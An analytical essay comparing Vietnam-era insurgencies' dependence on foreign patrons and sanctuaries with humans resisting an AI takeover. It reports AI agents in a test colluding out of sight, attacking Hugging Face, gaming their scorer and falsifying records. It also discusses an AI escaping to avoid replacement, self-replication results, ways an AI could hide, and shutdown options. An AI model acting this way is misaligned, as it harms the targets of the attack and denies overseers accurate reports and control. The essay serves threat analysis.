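The Viet Minh are better evidence, because the same movement fought the same enemy first without a patron and then with one. Between 1949 and 1951 its regular battalions more than tripled in number, and it moved from battalion-sized to division-sized operations. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but patrons' tendency to back movements already likely to win cannot explain a change within one movement.

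### Greece, Malaya, Algeria and Cuba

Greek communists fought their government from 1945 to 1949 with arms, training and refuge from Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania. Late in 1947 they began holding ground in the mountains as regular infantry. In 1948 the Greek army drove them from some of these positions, but they crossed the border, regrouped and returned. In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed the border, and the war was over by the end of the year.

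RAND gives two other reasons for the defeat. The communists chose to fight in the open with about 20,000 men against an army that grew to nearly 200,000, and that army became much more effective under a new commander in early 1949. The communists were already on the defensive when Tito acted. Losing Yugoslavia therefore probably hastened their defeat, because they could no longer retreat and recover as they had in 1948.

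Tito closed the Yugoslav border to the Greek communists because they had sided with Moscow after his quarrel with Stalin. Hanoi faced a similar choice when China and the Soviet Union fell out. It refused to side with either until the war was won, and kept its access to the Chinese railway and its supply of Soviet missiles.

In Malaya, a British colony until 1957, communist guerrillas began an uprising in 1948 and had lost by 1960. They received almost no weapons from abroad. Record attributes their defeat, like that of the Algerian nationalists who fought France, mainly to being cut off from outside aid. But the Malayan guerrillas might well have lost even with Chinese rifles, because they faced problems that the Viet Minh did not. Most of them came from the country's ethnic Chinese minority, so they had trouble winning over the Malay majority. The British moved about half a million rural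 people into guarded villages, which made it hard for the guerrillas to get food, and took away much of their cause by promising independence. In Vietnam, the Viet Minh led the main movement for independence, and France was slow to grant it.

Algeria is an awkward example for Record because the nationalists won independence in 1962, even though the French army had largely beaten them inside the country. The nationalists also had refuges in Morocco, Tunisia and Libya. Like the Vietnamese, they did not have to win on the battlefield once their enemy no longer wanted to continue the war.

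Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba won with much less outside help. In the summer of 1958 they had perhaps 300 full-time fighters and no great power behind them, against an army of 30,000 to 40,000. The army's offensive failed and its soldiers began to desert. The United States had withdrawn its political and military support from the Cuban government that March, further weakening an already demoralised army. This is part of the reason Castro could win without a powerful patron.

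### Hanoi's own decisions

Vietnamese leaders accepted that allies mattered. Giap later wrote that the Chinese revolution had a considerable influence on the war against France. But the leaders presented foreign help as support for a war they had chosen and organised themselves. Ang Cheng Guan, a historian who worked from Vietnamese, Chinese and Soviet sources, supports them on this. According to Xiao and Zhang, he concluded that Hanoi controlled its own decisions throughout the war, even though it depended on China and the Soviet Union.

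The timing of aid also supports the Vietnamese view. The party leaders decided on war in the South in 1959, years before China and the Soviet Union gave much aid. From 1956 to 1963 China's military aid averaged only 40 million yuan a year. After the summer of 1962 it supplied 90,000 rifles and other guns for the southern guerrillas, but deliveries rose steeply only in 1965, after the Americans had begun bombing. Hanoi went to war before it had the means to win, though it may have expected its allies to help.

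The recipient's organisation affected how useful the aid was. The Viet Minh could make good use of Chinese weapons after 1950 because they already had leaders and recruits. South Vietnam received far more aid but came to rely on American aircraft, which saved it in 1972 and were missing in 1975. RAND found that governments elsewhere that received foreign troops or air support did no better against insurgents than those that received no significant help, and that outside support nearly always made them dependent. But governments may ask for troops only when they are already losing, so the comparison probably understates how useful foreign troops are.

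### The help with the strongest evidence

The best-supported claim is that Hanoi could not have conquered the South without a steady supply of foreign weapons, ammunition and fuel. North Vietnam could not make tanks, missiles or heavy guns, and it could not have captured enough to equip an army of 1.2 million. Chinese records show how much China delivered, and the change in the Viet Minh after 1950 shows how much such supplies could help a movement that was already well organised. RAND's other cases also support the claim, even after allowing for patrons' tendency to back movements that were already likely to win.

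The evidence for the other kinds of help is weaker. China's threat to intervene may have helped Hanoi more than all the rifles it sent, because an American invasion of the North could have ended the war. But nobody knows whether Johnson would have invaded without that threat. Chinese labour is hard to assess because counts of the troops who provided it differ by a factor of eight, and China and Vietnam still dispute how much Chinese advice helped. Cambodia was useful, but Hanoi won even after losing its port and many of its stores there in 1970. The Trail was indispensable in the later years, mainly because the weapons reached the South along it.

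Outside help to South Vietnam also mattered. Hanoi won in 1975 even though China had cut its aid, but by then American aircraft no longer came to South Vietnam's defence.

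## Could humans resisting an AI takeover have a patron?

People fighting an AI might need outside help even more than Hanoi did, because the factories, power stations and networks around them could belong to the enemy. China and the Soviet Union were able to help Hanoi because they met four conditions:

1. They were outside the attacker's control.
2. They were strong enough to matter to it.
3. They gained something if the resistance lasted.
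4. They could reach the resistance in time.

The United States could not tell Chinese factories what to make or Soviet officers whom to train. China was strong enough to make an invasion of the North look dangerous, and Soviet missiles made air raids more expensive. Both countries had their own reasons to help, including their rivalry and China's wish to keep an American army away from its border. Help comes in time if

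time the resistance can last alone > time the patron needs to notice, decide and deliver

The Viet Minh had already lasted three years when China recognised the DRV in January 1950, and Chinese guns began to arrive that spring.

A patron is useful only if it meets every condition. Yugoslavia, for example, could still have supplied the Greek communists in 1949, but it no longer gained from helping them.

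In an AI takeover, the possible patrons are a state that the AI does not control, an AI developer whose systems still obey it, a rival misaligned AI, and AI systems that side with humans. The chance of getting help from each depends on how the takeover happens. In a slow takeover, an AI might seize one country over a year or two while other countries kept their own governments and armies. In a fast one, AI systems would act in every major country within days or weeks. The table gives rough judgements.

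| Possible patron | Outside the attacker's control? | Strong enough? | Gains if the resistance lasts? | In time, slow takeover? | In time, fast takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes, if its own AI is separate | Very few states | Yes, unless the AI offers it a better deal | Probably | No |
| Developer with obedient AI | Hard to verify | If its AI is nearly as capable | Yes | Probably | Only if already prepared |
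| Rival misaligned AI | Yes | If it is nearly as capable | Only until a deal pays better | Probably | Possibly |
| AI systems that side with humans | Only on computers the attacker has not seized | Depends on how many there are | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post argues that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined without being any cleverer than people. In his simplified example, the first AI able to do any job that a person can do from a computer appears around 2036. It takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run it for

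10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. Their number would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. They could also earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

These numbers do not rule out a patron. AIs without bodies need electricity and machines, and Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for them by switching off servers. He also explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans. If they all did, including the ones people relied on for help, the only possible patron would be a state that used no advanced AI, and it would probably be too weak. If some AIs did not join in, they or the people who controlled them could be patrons.

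### A state that the AI does not control

In a slow takeover, a state would be the closest equivalent to Hanoi's patrons. It could send weapons, computers and specialists, and threaten to destroy the data centres that the AI ran on. That threat would deter the AI much less if it had copies in other countries. Bombing power stations would also hurt the people the patron was trying to help.

Few states could be a patron to humans resisting an AI that controlled the United States or China. The strongest candidate in either case would be the other country. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the advanced American chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own. Separate chips and AI systems would make it harder for an American AI to take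 over China as well. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind with its chips. If he is right, it might be independent enough to be a patron but not strong enough. He was defending American limits on chip sales, so he had a reason to say they were working.

A state would have good reason to help, since it might be taken over next. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Cold Takes post argues that people would unite against an AI takeover more readily than they do in civil wars, because a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone. The commenter admits that humanity has an imperfect record of solving shared problems.

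The Spanish conquests are evidence against expecting this unity. Kokotajlo writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and won over local peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Spain later broke its treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

An AI could look for allies in the same way. It could offer a government new technology, protection or the defeat of an old enemy. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people with promises of better treatment after the takeover, and thinks they might strike a deal with a government to defend some territory. So a state outside the AI's control could become the AI's ally instead of the resistance's patron. Tlaxcala, an independent state, joined Cortés after decades of war with the Aztecs. Many governments today have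 a neighbour they fear more than an AI.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference between them is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Taiwan's UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round that month, and that the two sides set the next for 27 November.

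Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent then said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

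A US-China incident channel could help a patron notice a takeover sooner, but it is not ready. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

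Deciding to help would be harder than noticing that help was needed. The announced terms do not commit either country to help the other's people if their government loses control. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Each government might suspect that an attack by an AI in the other country was really an attack by that country. An AI that had captured one government could also use the channel to send false reassurances to the other.

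### A rival misaligned AI

A patron does not have to care about the people it helps. China and the Soviet Union armed Hanoi partly to outdo each other, and a misaligned AI might arm humans to weaken a competitor.

It might also make a deal with the competitor. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for control of the world, which is worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer to split the world equally. Now suppose helping the human resistance would raise the rival's chance of winning to 70 per cent.

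| | Rival's chance of winning | Rival expects from war | Attacker expects from war | A deal that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the humans | 50% | 40 | 40 | 50 each |
| With the humans | 70% | 60 | 20 | 70 for the rival, 30 for the attacker |

In the second case, both AIs still do better by making a deal. The humans have raised the rival's share from 50 to 70 but get nothing themselves. Patrons in the Vietnam wars also put their own bargains first, as China and the Soviet Union did at Geneva.

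Such a deal could fail if each AI expected to win, or if neither trusted the other to keep its word. The same commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum says that even a small difference in goals might stop powerful AIs from cooperating, and that fierce early competition might give humans time to react. The person replying, apparently Karnofsky, says it is unclear whether AIs would share many goals or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans, but that each is at least reasonably likely if developers build all the AIs in very similar ways.

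Kokotajlo doubts that the attackers' quarrels would save the defenders. While Cortés was in Mexico, the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the Aztec capital, marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals and took the survivors into his own army. The Aztecs used the opportunity to besiege the Spaniards in the palace and drive them out of the city with heavy losses, but less than a year later Cortés returned with his allies for the final assault.

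That opening gave the Aztecs time but no patron, since neither Spanish faction armed them. A rival AI might arm human resisters, but they could end up under the rival's control. The commenter compares them to animals that benefit from a human war, after which humans still hold most of the power. Accepting aid was safer for Hanoi because neither the Soviet Union nor China was trying to rule Vietnam.

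### What the Hugging Face attack shows

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

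The agents organised themselves quickly. The agent that started the main message board first posted on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of the 11th hundreds were attacking Hugging Face together. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments because the results would help the others. They set up rules for sharing equipment, though these sometimes broke down into conflicts.

This is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission, and it makes Karnofsky's assumption more plausible. It is weak evidence about rivals, because around 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also shared the aim of tricking the program that scored them, since many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked,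 and nothing suggests they were trying to seize power. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

Cooperation among Chinese soldiers is little evidence of whether China would cooperate with the Soviet Union. Likewise, we can't learn from the attack whether AIs from different developers, with different aims, would fight or make a deal. The attack does suggest that copies of the same model could end up on the same side, even if they worked for different customers in different countries. A state that relied on the same model as the attacker might then not be outside the attacker's control.

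### A developer whose AI still obeys it

An AI developer is the only human organisation that could give a resistance an AI nearly as capable as the attacker. That AI could defend networks, find flaws in the attacker's software and plan operations. The developer could also send help much faster than Moscow, which needed about three weeks to move crated MiGs across China by rail. But it would have no army or territory. In a slow takeover, a developer in the occupied country would soon be within the attacker's reach, and one abroad would depend on its own government for protection.

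It would be harder to know whether the AI still obeyed. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had six days at OpenAI to check more than a thousand very long records. They could not have read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule it out.

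The agents had also tried to falsify the records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators reviewed contained false entries about an agent's actions, though all the ones they found were small tests. The investigators had OpenAI's help and worked undisturbed. During a takeover, a developer might have only days to decide whether to trust its AI to defend a country.

A patron could use an older, simpler model that it trusted more, though it would give up strength for reliability. Weaker equipment can still be useful. The SA-2 was a dated missile by 1965, and the Americans still had to spend a great deal to avoid it. But American pilots understood the missile well and learned to dodge it, and an AI might find an older model's weaknesses much faster.

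### AI systems that side with humans

Some AI systems might help humans because of their own values, even if nobody could order them to. They would be the fastest patrons because they would already be in place. If a tenth of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies sided with humans, the resistance would have 30 million skilled workers. But copies of one model would probably choose alike, so the share is more likely to be near zero or near 100 per cent.

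The Hugging Face attack is not encouraging here either. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part, but a patron would have to do much more than that and defend the victim.

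Friendly AI systems would run on computers the attacker could seize or switch off. People would also struggle to tell them from AIs that were only pretending to be friendly. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between humans in which one side has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down the rest. People who accepted an AI patron could therefore be helping the takeover they meant to stop.

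Hanoi reduced its dependence on foreign operators by training its own crews, who took over the Soviet missiles within a few years. Humans might never learn to do what their AI patron did for them, and then they could not manage without it and would have little leverage if its aims changed. Several AI patrons from different developers would help, as having two patrons helped Hanoi, unless the AIs reached an agreement with each other.

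### A fast takeover everywhere at once

A fast global takeover would leave no state outside the fighting to act as China did. Governments that survived the first days would be resisting too and would have nothing to spare for others. The Hugging Face agents went from a first message to a joint attack in less than three days. China took about three months after recognising the DRV to send it guns, even though the two shared a border and China had no enemy on its own soil.

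Any patron would have to be ready before the takeover began. A developer might keep a trusted AI on computers with no network connection, or a state might keep forces that did not rely on AI. Both precautions depend on people taking the danger seriously in advance. One of the three investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

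An AI that could plan ahead would probably prefer a fast takeover for the same reason. Karnofsky compares the AIs to people planning a revolution, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they see a real chance of winning together. Seizing one country first would warn every other government and leave them able to aid the resistance. An AI might still have to move early and in one place, for example if its developer was about to shut it down or if it thought a rival AI might act first.

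If people held out somewhere after a fast takeover, their best hope of finding a patron would be a later quarrel among the winners. The Spanish conquerors of Peru fought a civil war some years after Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers in 1532. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, had already rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. The Spaniards put down further rebellions while fighting one another, and by 1572 they controlled the whole region.

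## Could humans resisting an AI takeover have a sanctuary?

A patron can do little for people who have nowhere safe to receive its help. Hanoi's soldiers could use China, the Cambodian border camps and the roads through Laos because the Americans either could not stop them or chose not to try hard enough. People fighting an AI would need places it could not reach or preferred to leave alone.

### Reasons for an AI to hold back

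An AI might fear a state with nuclear weapons, if one remained outside its control. A misaligned AI might not care how many people died in a nuclear war, but it would care about the chips, power stations and factories it ran on. Such a state could shelter people on its own soil, as China sheltered Viet Minh units in training. The protection would end if the AI got into the computers and communications the state needed to launch its weapons, and the state's leaders might not find out until they tried to launch them.

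An AI might also need people to work for it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a 2025 study in which he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to ask whether an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that it would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without human support.

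An AI that lacked the last ability would have to keep power station crews, miners and chip factory staff alive. But it would not need most of humanity, and the workers it did need would live where its control was tightest, so fighters would struggle to find refuge among them. The workers would have leverage, because they could stop work or damage the machines, but they might also depend on the AI for food. Their protection would last only until robots could do their jobs.

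The third reason is indifference. An AI would leave a refuge alone as long as

harm it expects from the refuge < cost of attacking the refuge

Suppose an AI would lose 5 units of whatever it values by attacking a remote island, and expects to lose only 0.1 units to the islanders' fishing boats if it leaves them alone. It has no reason to attack. If a resistance then uses the island to plan raids on data centres, and the expected loss rises to 20 units, the AI now has a reason to attack. So the AI's indifference protects people only while they do not fight. The Cambodian border camps lost their protection in 1969 for a similar reason.

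Attacking would also become easier as the AI built more machines. Eventually it might clear even a harmless community to use the land.

### Places an AI could not reach

To harm people, an AI needs a network connection to something near them, a machine it can send or a human helper. A village without computers is safe from hacking but not from aircraft. At the start of a takeover, though, an AI would have only the existing machines it could seize, so remote places with few robots might be beyond its reach for months or years.

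Hiding would probably be harder than it was in Laos. The Americans could watch only the roads they knew about, and they had too few analysts to study everything their aircraft photographed. An AI that controlled satellites could examine every image. It might still struggle to tell a resistance camp from a village, but that would protect the camp only if the AI wanted to spare villages.

People could also try to defend places well enough that an AI couldn't reach them. *Hardening Against AI Takeover Is Difficult, But We Should Try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another RAND paper, which suggests that engineers could design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If that worked, a whole city could be a sanctuary. The post adds that it would also protect people from a rogue state or company that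 controlled a superintelligence. But the defenders would have to fix every important flaw before the AI found it, and the AI might be much better at finding flaws.

Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for any AI to kill them all, and then tried to disprove it. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They considered engineered diseases a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of diseases could kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. They also concluded that very powerful industrial greenhouse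 gases could in principle leave no habitable refuge, if an AI could make enough of them without being stopped.

So in the team's analysis, isolation was the main obstacle to extinction by disease, but it would not protect people from a ruined climate. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried, without estimating how likely that is, and considered three methods that people already knew about. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a more intelligent AI need not choose any of them. This is a fair criticism of any claim that refuges would be safe, though a commenter pointed out that the reply gives no example of a better method.

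### Surviving and resisting

Such a disease would leave 800,000 survivors, fewer than the 1.2 million soldiers the PAVN had in 1975. They would include children and old people and be scattered across every continent. If they were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be about one person per 190 square kilometres. They might rebuild humanity if the AI left them alone, but they could hardly fight it.

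Places where people could survive a takeover are often too remote to fight from. Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, has fewer than 300 residents and lies more than 2,000 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. That distance would make it hard for a disease or an army to reach the island, but just as hard for the residents to leave and attack anything. The Cambodian camps, by contrast, were useful because they were close to the war.

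A larger refuge could do more. New Zealand has about five million people, grows much more food than they eat and generates most of its electricity from water, underground heat and wind. But it imports its petrol, diesel and computer chips. Unlike North Vietnam, it might have no patron to send it weapons, and it would then have to fight with those it already had.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI would not have to kill many people to win. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The example makes conquest look too easy, because the Dutch army had already been losing to the German invasion for four days, and the Dutch government escaped to London and kept fighting from there. The Viet Minh lost far more people and did not give up. Still, the Observatory is right that taking control is much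 easier than causing extinction, so the survival of some people would be weak evidence that they could still win.

It also argues that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because it could finish off the survivors whenever it liked. That would be a serious disadvantage for a resistance. Delay usually helped Hanoi because American voters grew tired of the war, but an AI would have no voters. It could use the time to build robots and factories while the people in the refuge used up their medicine and spare parts. They would gain from waiting only if something went wrong for the AI, such as a fight with a rival AI or a breakdown it could not repair.

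### The AI's own sanctuaries

In many takeover scenarios the AI would be the one that needed somewhere to hide, at least at first. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes that if the threat became obvious while most AI servers were in a few places, people could attack or shut down those places. The AIs would therefore want what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without interference.

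Karnofsky describes several ways an AI could get such a refuge. Human allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary property. AIs could also use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work. Hak Ly, the false trucking firm in Cambodia, was a similar disguise. An AI might also gather enough weapons and allies to make an attack costly, or let people see that it was behaving badly while hiding how dangerous it was. Karnofsky says the post is speculative and meant to give examples, so it is better evidence that such a refuge is possible than that an AI would get one.

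The protections Hanoi enjoyed have rough equivalents.

| Protection in the Vietnam wars | Equivalent for an AI | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| China, which the Americans feared to bomb | Servers in a country that others fear to attack | That country's government shuts them down |
| Cambodian camps that Sihanouk tolerated | Servers that a human ally rents or a company runs unknowingly | The owner finds out or changes sides |
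| A southern headquarters that the Americans never found | Copies hidden on hacked computers | Better detection |
| Soviet and Chinese supplies | Electricity and chips | People cut them off |

The first row differs in an important way, because China wanted Hanoi to win, while a government that found a rogue AI on its territory would usually want to get rid of it. Other countries could ask that government for help instead of attacking, but they would have to persuade it that the danger was real. It might suspect a trick to damage its AI industry, or prefer to make a deal with the AI.

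RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. If the US blamed China for an AI's attack, or bombed a Chinese data centre to stop one, it could start a war. Fear of war between states could protect an AI, much as it protected Hanoi.

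### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI could hide in many places only if it could copy itself to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR all treat this ability, called self-replication, as a key part of scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

*RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities. An AI must get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain money or computers, install itself on a new machine, and keep access to that machine while evading human control. The tests measure these abilities separately in closed environments, with imitations of services such as cloud providers.

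The best of seven models had a better than even chance of passing at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 tests, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time will pass at least once in ten tries about half the time, if the tries are independent. The models did well at renting computers but failed completely at a test that required a false identity document. Some results may understate what they could do, because models sometimes avoided a task that seemed ethically doubtful or noticed that the environment was a simulation.

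Later models improved quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the tests, while two models passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. They were still weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The Institute had also found no sign of models trying to replicate without instructions.

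Palisade Research has since combined some of these steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the first experiment in which an AI broke into another computer and installed a working copy of itself there. The copy then did the same to another machine, and the process continued over three transfers. Earlier researchers had shown replication only when the AI already had access to the target. The result weakens the Institute's 2025 judgement that models struggled with the later steps, but a test does not show that an AI could survive on the open internet with people hunting for it.

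Palisade also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which broke in and installed a model 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, three such transfers in a row would succeed about half the time. But the researchers had supplied the model it installed, Qwen3.5, so Opus 4.6 did not have to steal its own weights from Anthropic. In the 2025 tests, models had struggled when realistic defences guarded the weights. An AI whose developer has published its weights would not face this obstacle, because anyone can download them.

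Copies of an AI would be harder to deal with than the trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, because Hanoi had to get each new truck from abroad, while a copy could make its own replacements on any suitable computer it found. If each copy made two more before defenders found and deleted it, they would have to stop at least half of the copies from copying themselves just to keep the number from growing. It helps the defenders that a large model fills the memory of one or more specialised chips, so it could not hide on most home computers.

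### RAND's options for countering a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the government. He chose three measures that the country might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can say how many computers this would disable, because buildings shield what is inside them. The pulse would also wreck the power and communications people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. Vermeer thinks this option might make sense only in the most extreme circumstances, and perhaps not even then.

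The second is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the copies to spread and work together. The network has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many firms have private connections. Vermeer doubts that the United States could shut all of this down without other countries' help, and thinks a clever AI would probably find another way through. Even a successful shutdown would leave the existing copies running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

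The third is to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two but highly speculative. A program under tight human control might be too limited to beat an uncontrolled AI, and one with more freedom might become a second threat. One advantage for the defenders is that they could give their program whole data centres while the rogue AI searched for computers to break into.

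Vermeer concludes that these measures probably would not work, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such an AI and agreeing plans before a crisis. His paper is weaker evidence about smaller measures. He left out cutting power to particular data centres and deterring or bargaining with the AI, though he thought these would probably be important. He also assumed the worst case, an AI that had already spread worldwide and could survive without human maintenance, and people who noticed it earlier would have better choices.

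### Cutting off electricity and chips

An AI's main supplies would be electricity and chips. People could try to cut them off, but if the AI could manage with very little of its normal supply, they would have the same difficulty the Americans had when they bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos.

In Karnofsky's example, 300 million copies of an AI each need 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. It could therefore run about ten copies at 140 watts each. Running all 300 million would take roughly 30 million chips and 42 gigawatts, a little over 1 per cent of the world's electricity.

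| Share of the AI's electricity that people cut off | Power left | Copies still running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 gigawatts | 300 million |
| 90% | 4.2 gigawatts | 30 million |
| 99% | 420 megawatts | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 42 megawatts | 300,000 |

After a 99 per cent cut, the AI would still have about as many copies as the American armed forces have members, including reserves. A few dozen large wind turbines could power the copies in the last row. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since nobody knows how much computing a human-level AI would need and chips rarely reach their top speed. But over a wide range of figures, cutting most of the power would slow an AI down without getting rid of it, and would do great harm to people who needed the same electricity for hospitals, water and food.

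An AI trying to win would need much more than one trying only to survive, because it would have to run factories, robots and vehicles, which are large, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. The PAVN had a similar problem when it fought in the open during its 1972 offensive. People would probably have their best chance of cutting an AI's supply line during an offensive like that.

If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 35 per cent after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. But it would struggle to make new ones. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build, and the factories and the company both depend on many specialised suppliers and skilled workers. People who held or destroyed those factories could stop the AI from growing long before its existing chips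 wore out.

### Would an AI wait until no refuge mattered?

All of these limits could be temporary, and a capable AI would know that. If misaligned AIs waited until they had a good chance of winning, as Karnofsky expects, they might by then run the power stations and chip factories without human help and have machines on every continent. In that case, they would have little need to fear a refuge or to hide in one themselves.

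*Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI*, a forum post, describes why an AI might be unable to wait. Developers keep replacing their models, and a misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals. To ensure this, it would have to secretly solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its maker intends. If it judged this too risky, it might escape its developer's control and try to survive on its own. In the post's imagined scenario, alarmed employees tell the public, and some commentators claim that humans are at war with a network of rogue copies.

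The choice depends on how fast the AI's prospects improve and how likely its developer is to replace it first. An AI would do better to wait if

(1 − chance of replacement) × chance of winning later > chance of winning now

If an AI's chance of winning would rise from 20 to 60 per cent over a year, it should wait unless its chance of being replaced in that year is above about 67 per cent. At 50 per cent, waiting still gives it a 30 per cent chance overall. The threshold would be lower if its prospects were improving more slowly. The risk of replacement might well be above 67 per cent at companies that release new models every few months. The AI might also avoid the choice if it could persuade its developers to keep it, or if its successor's goals were close enough to its own.

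An AI that fled early would probably still need people to run power stations and make chips. People would hold nearly all the territory, so they would need refuges much less than the AI would.
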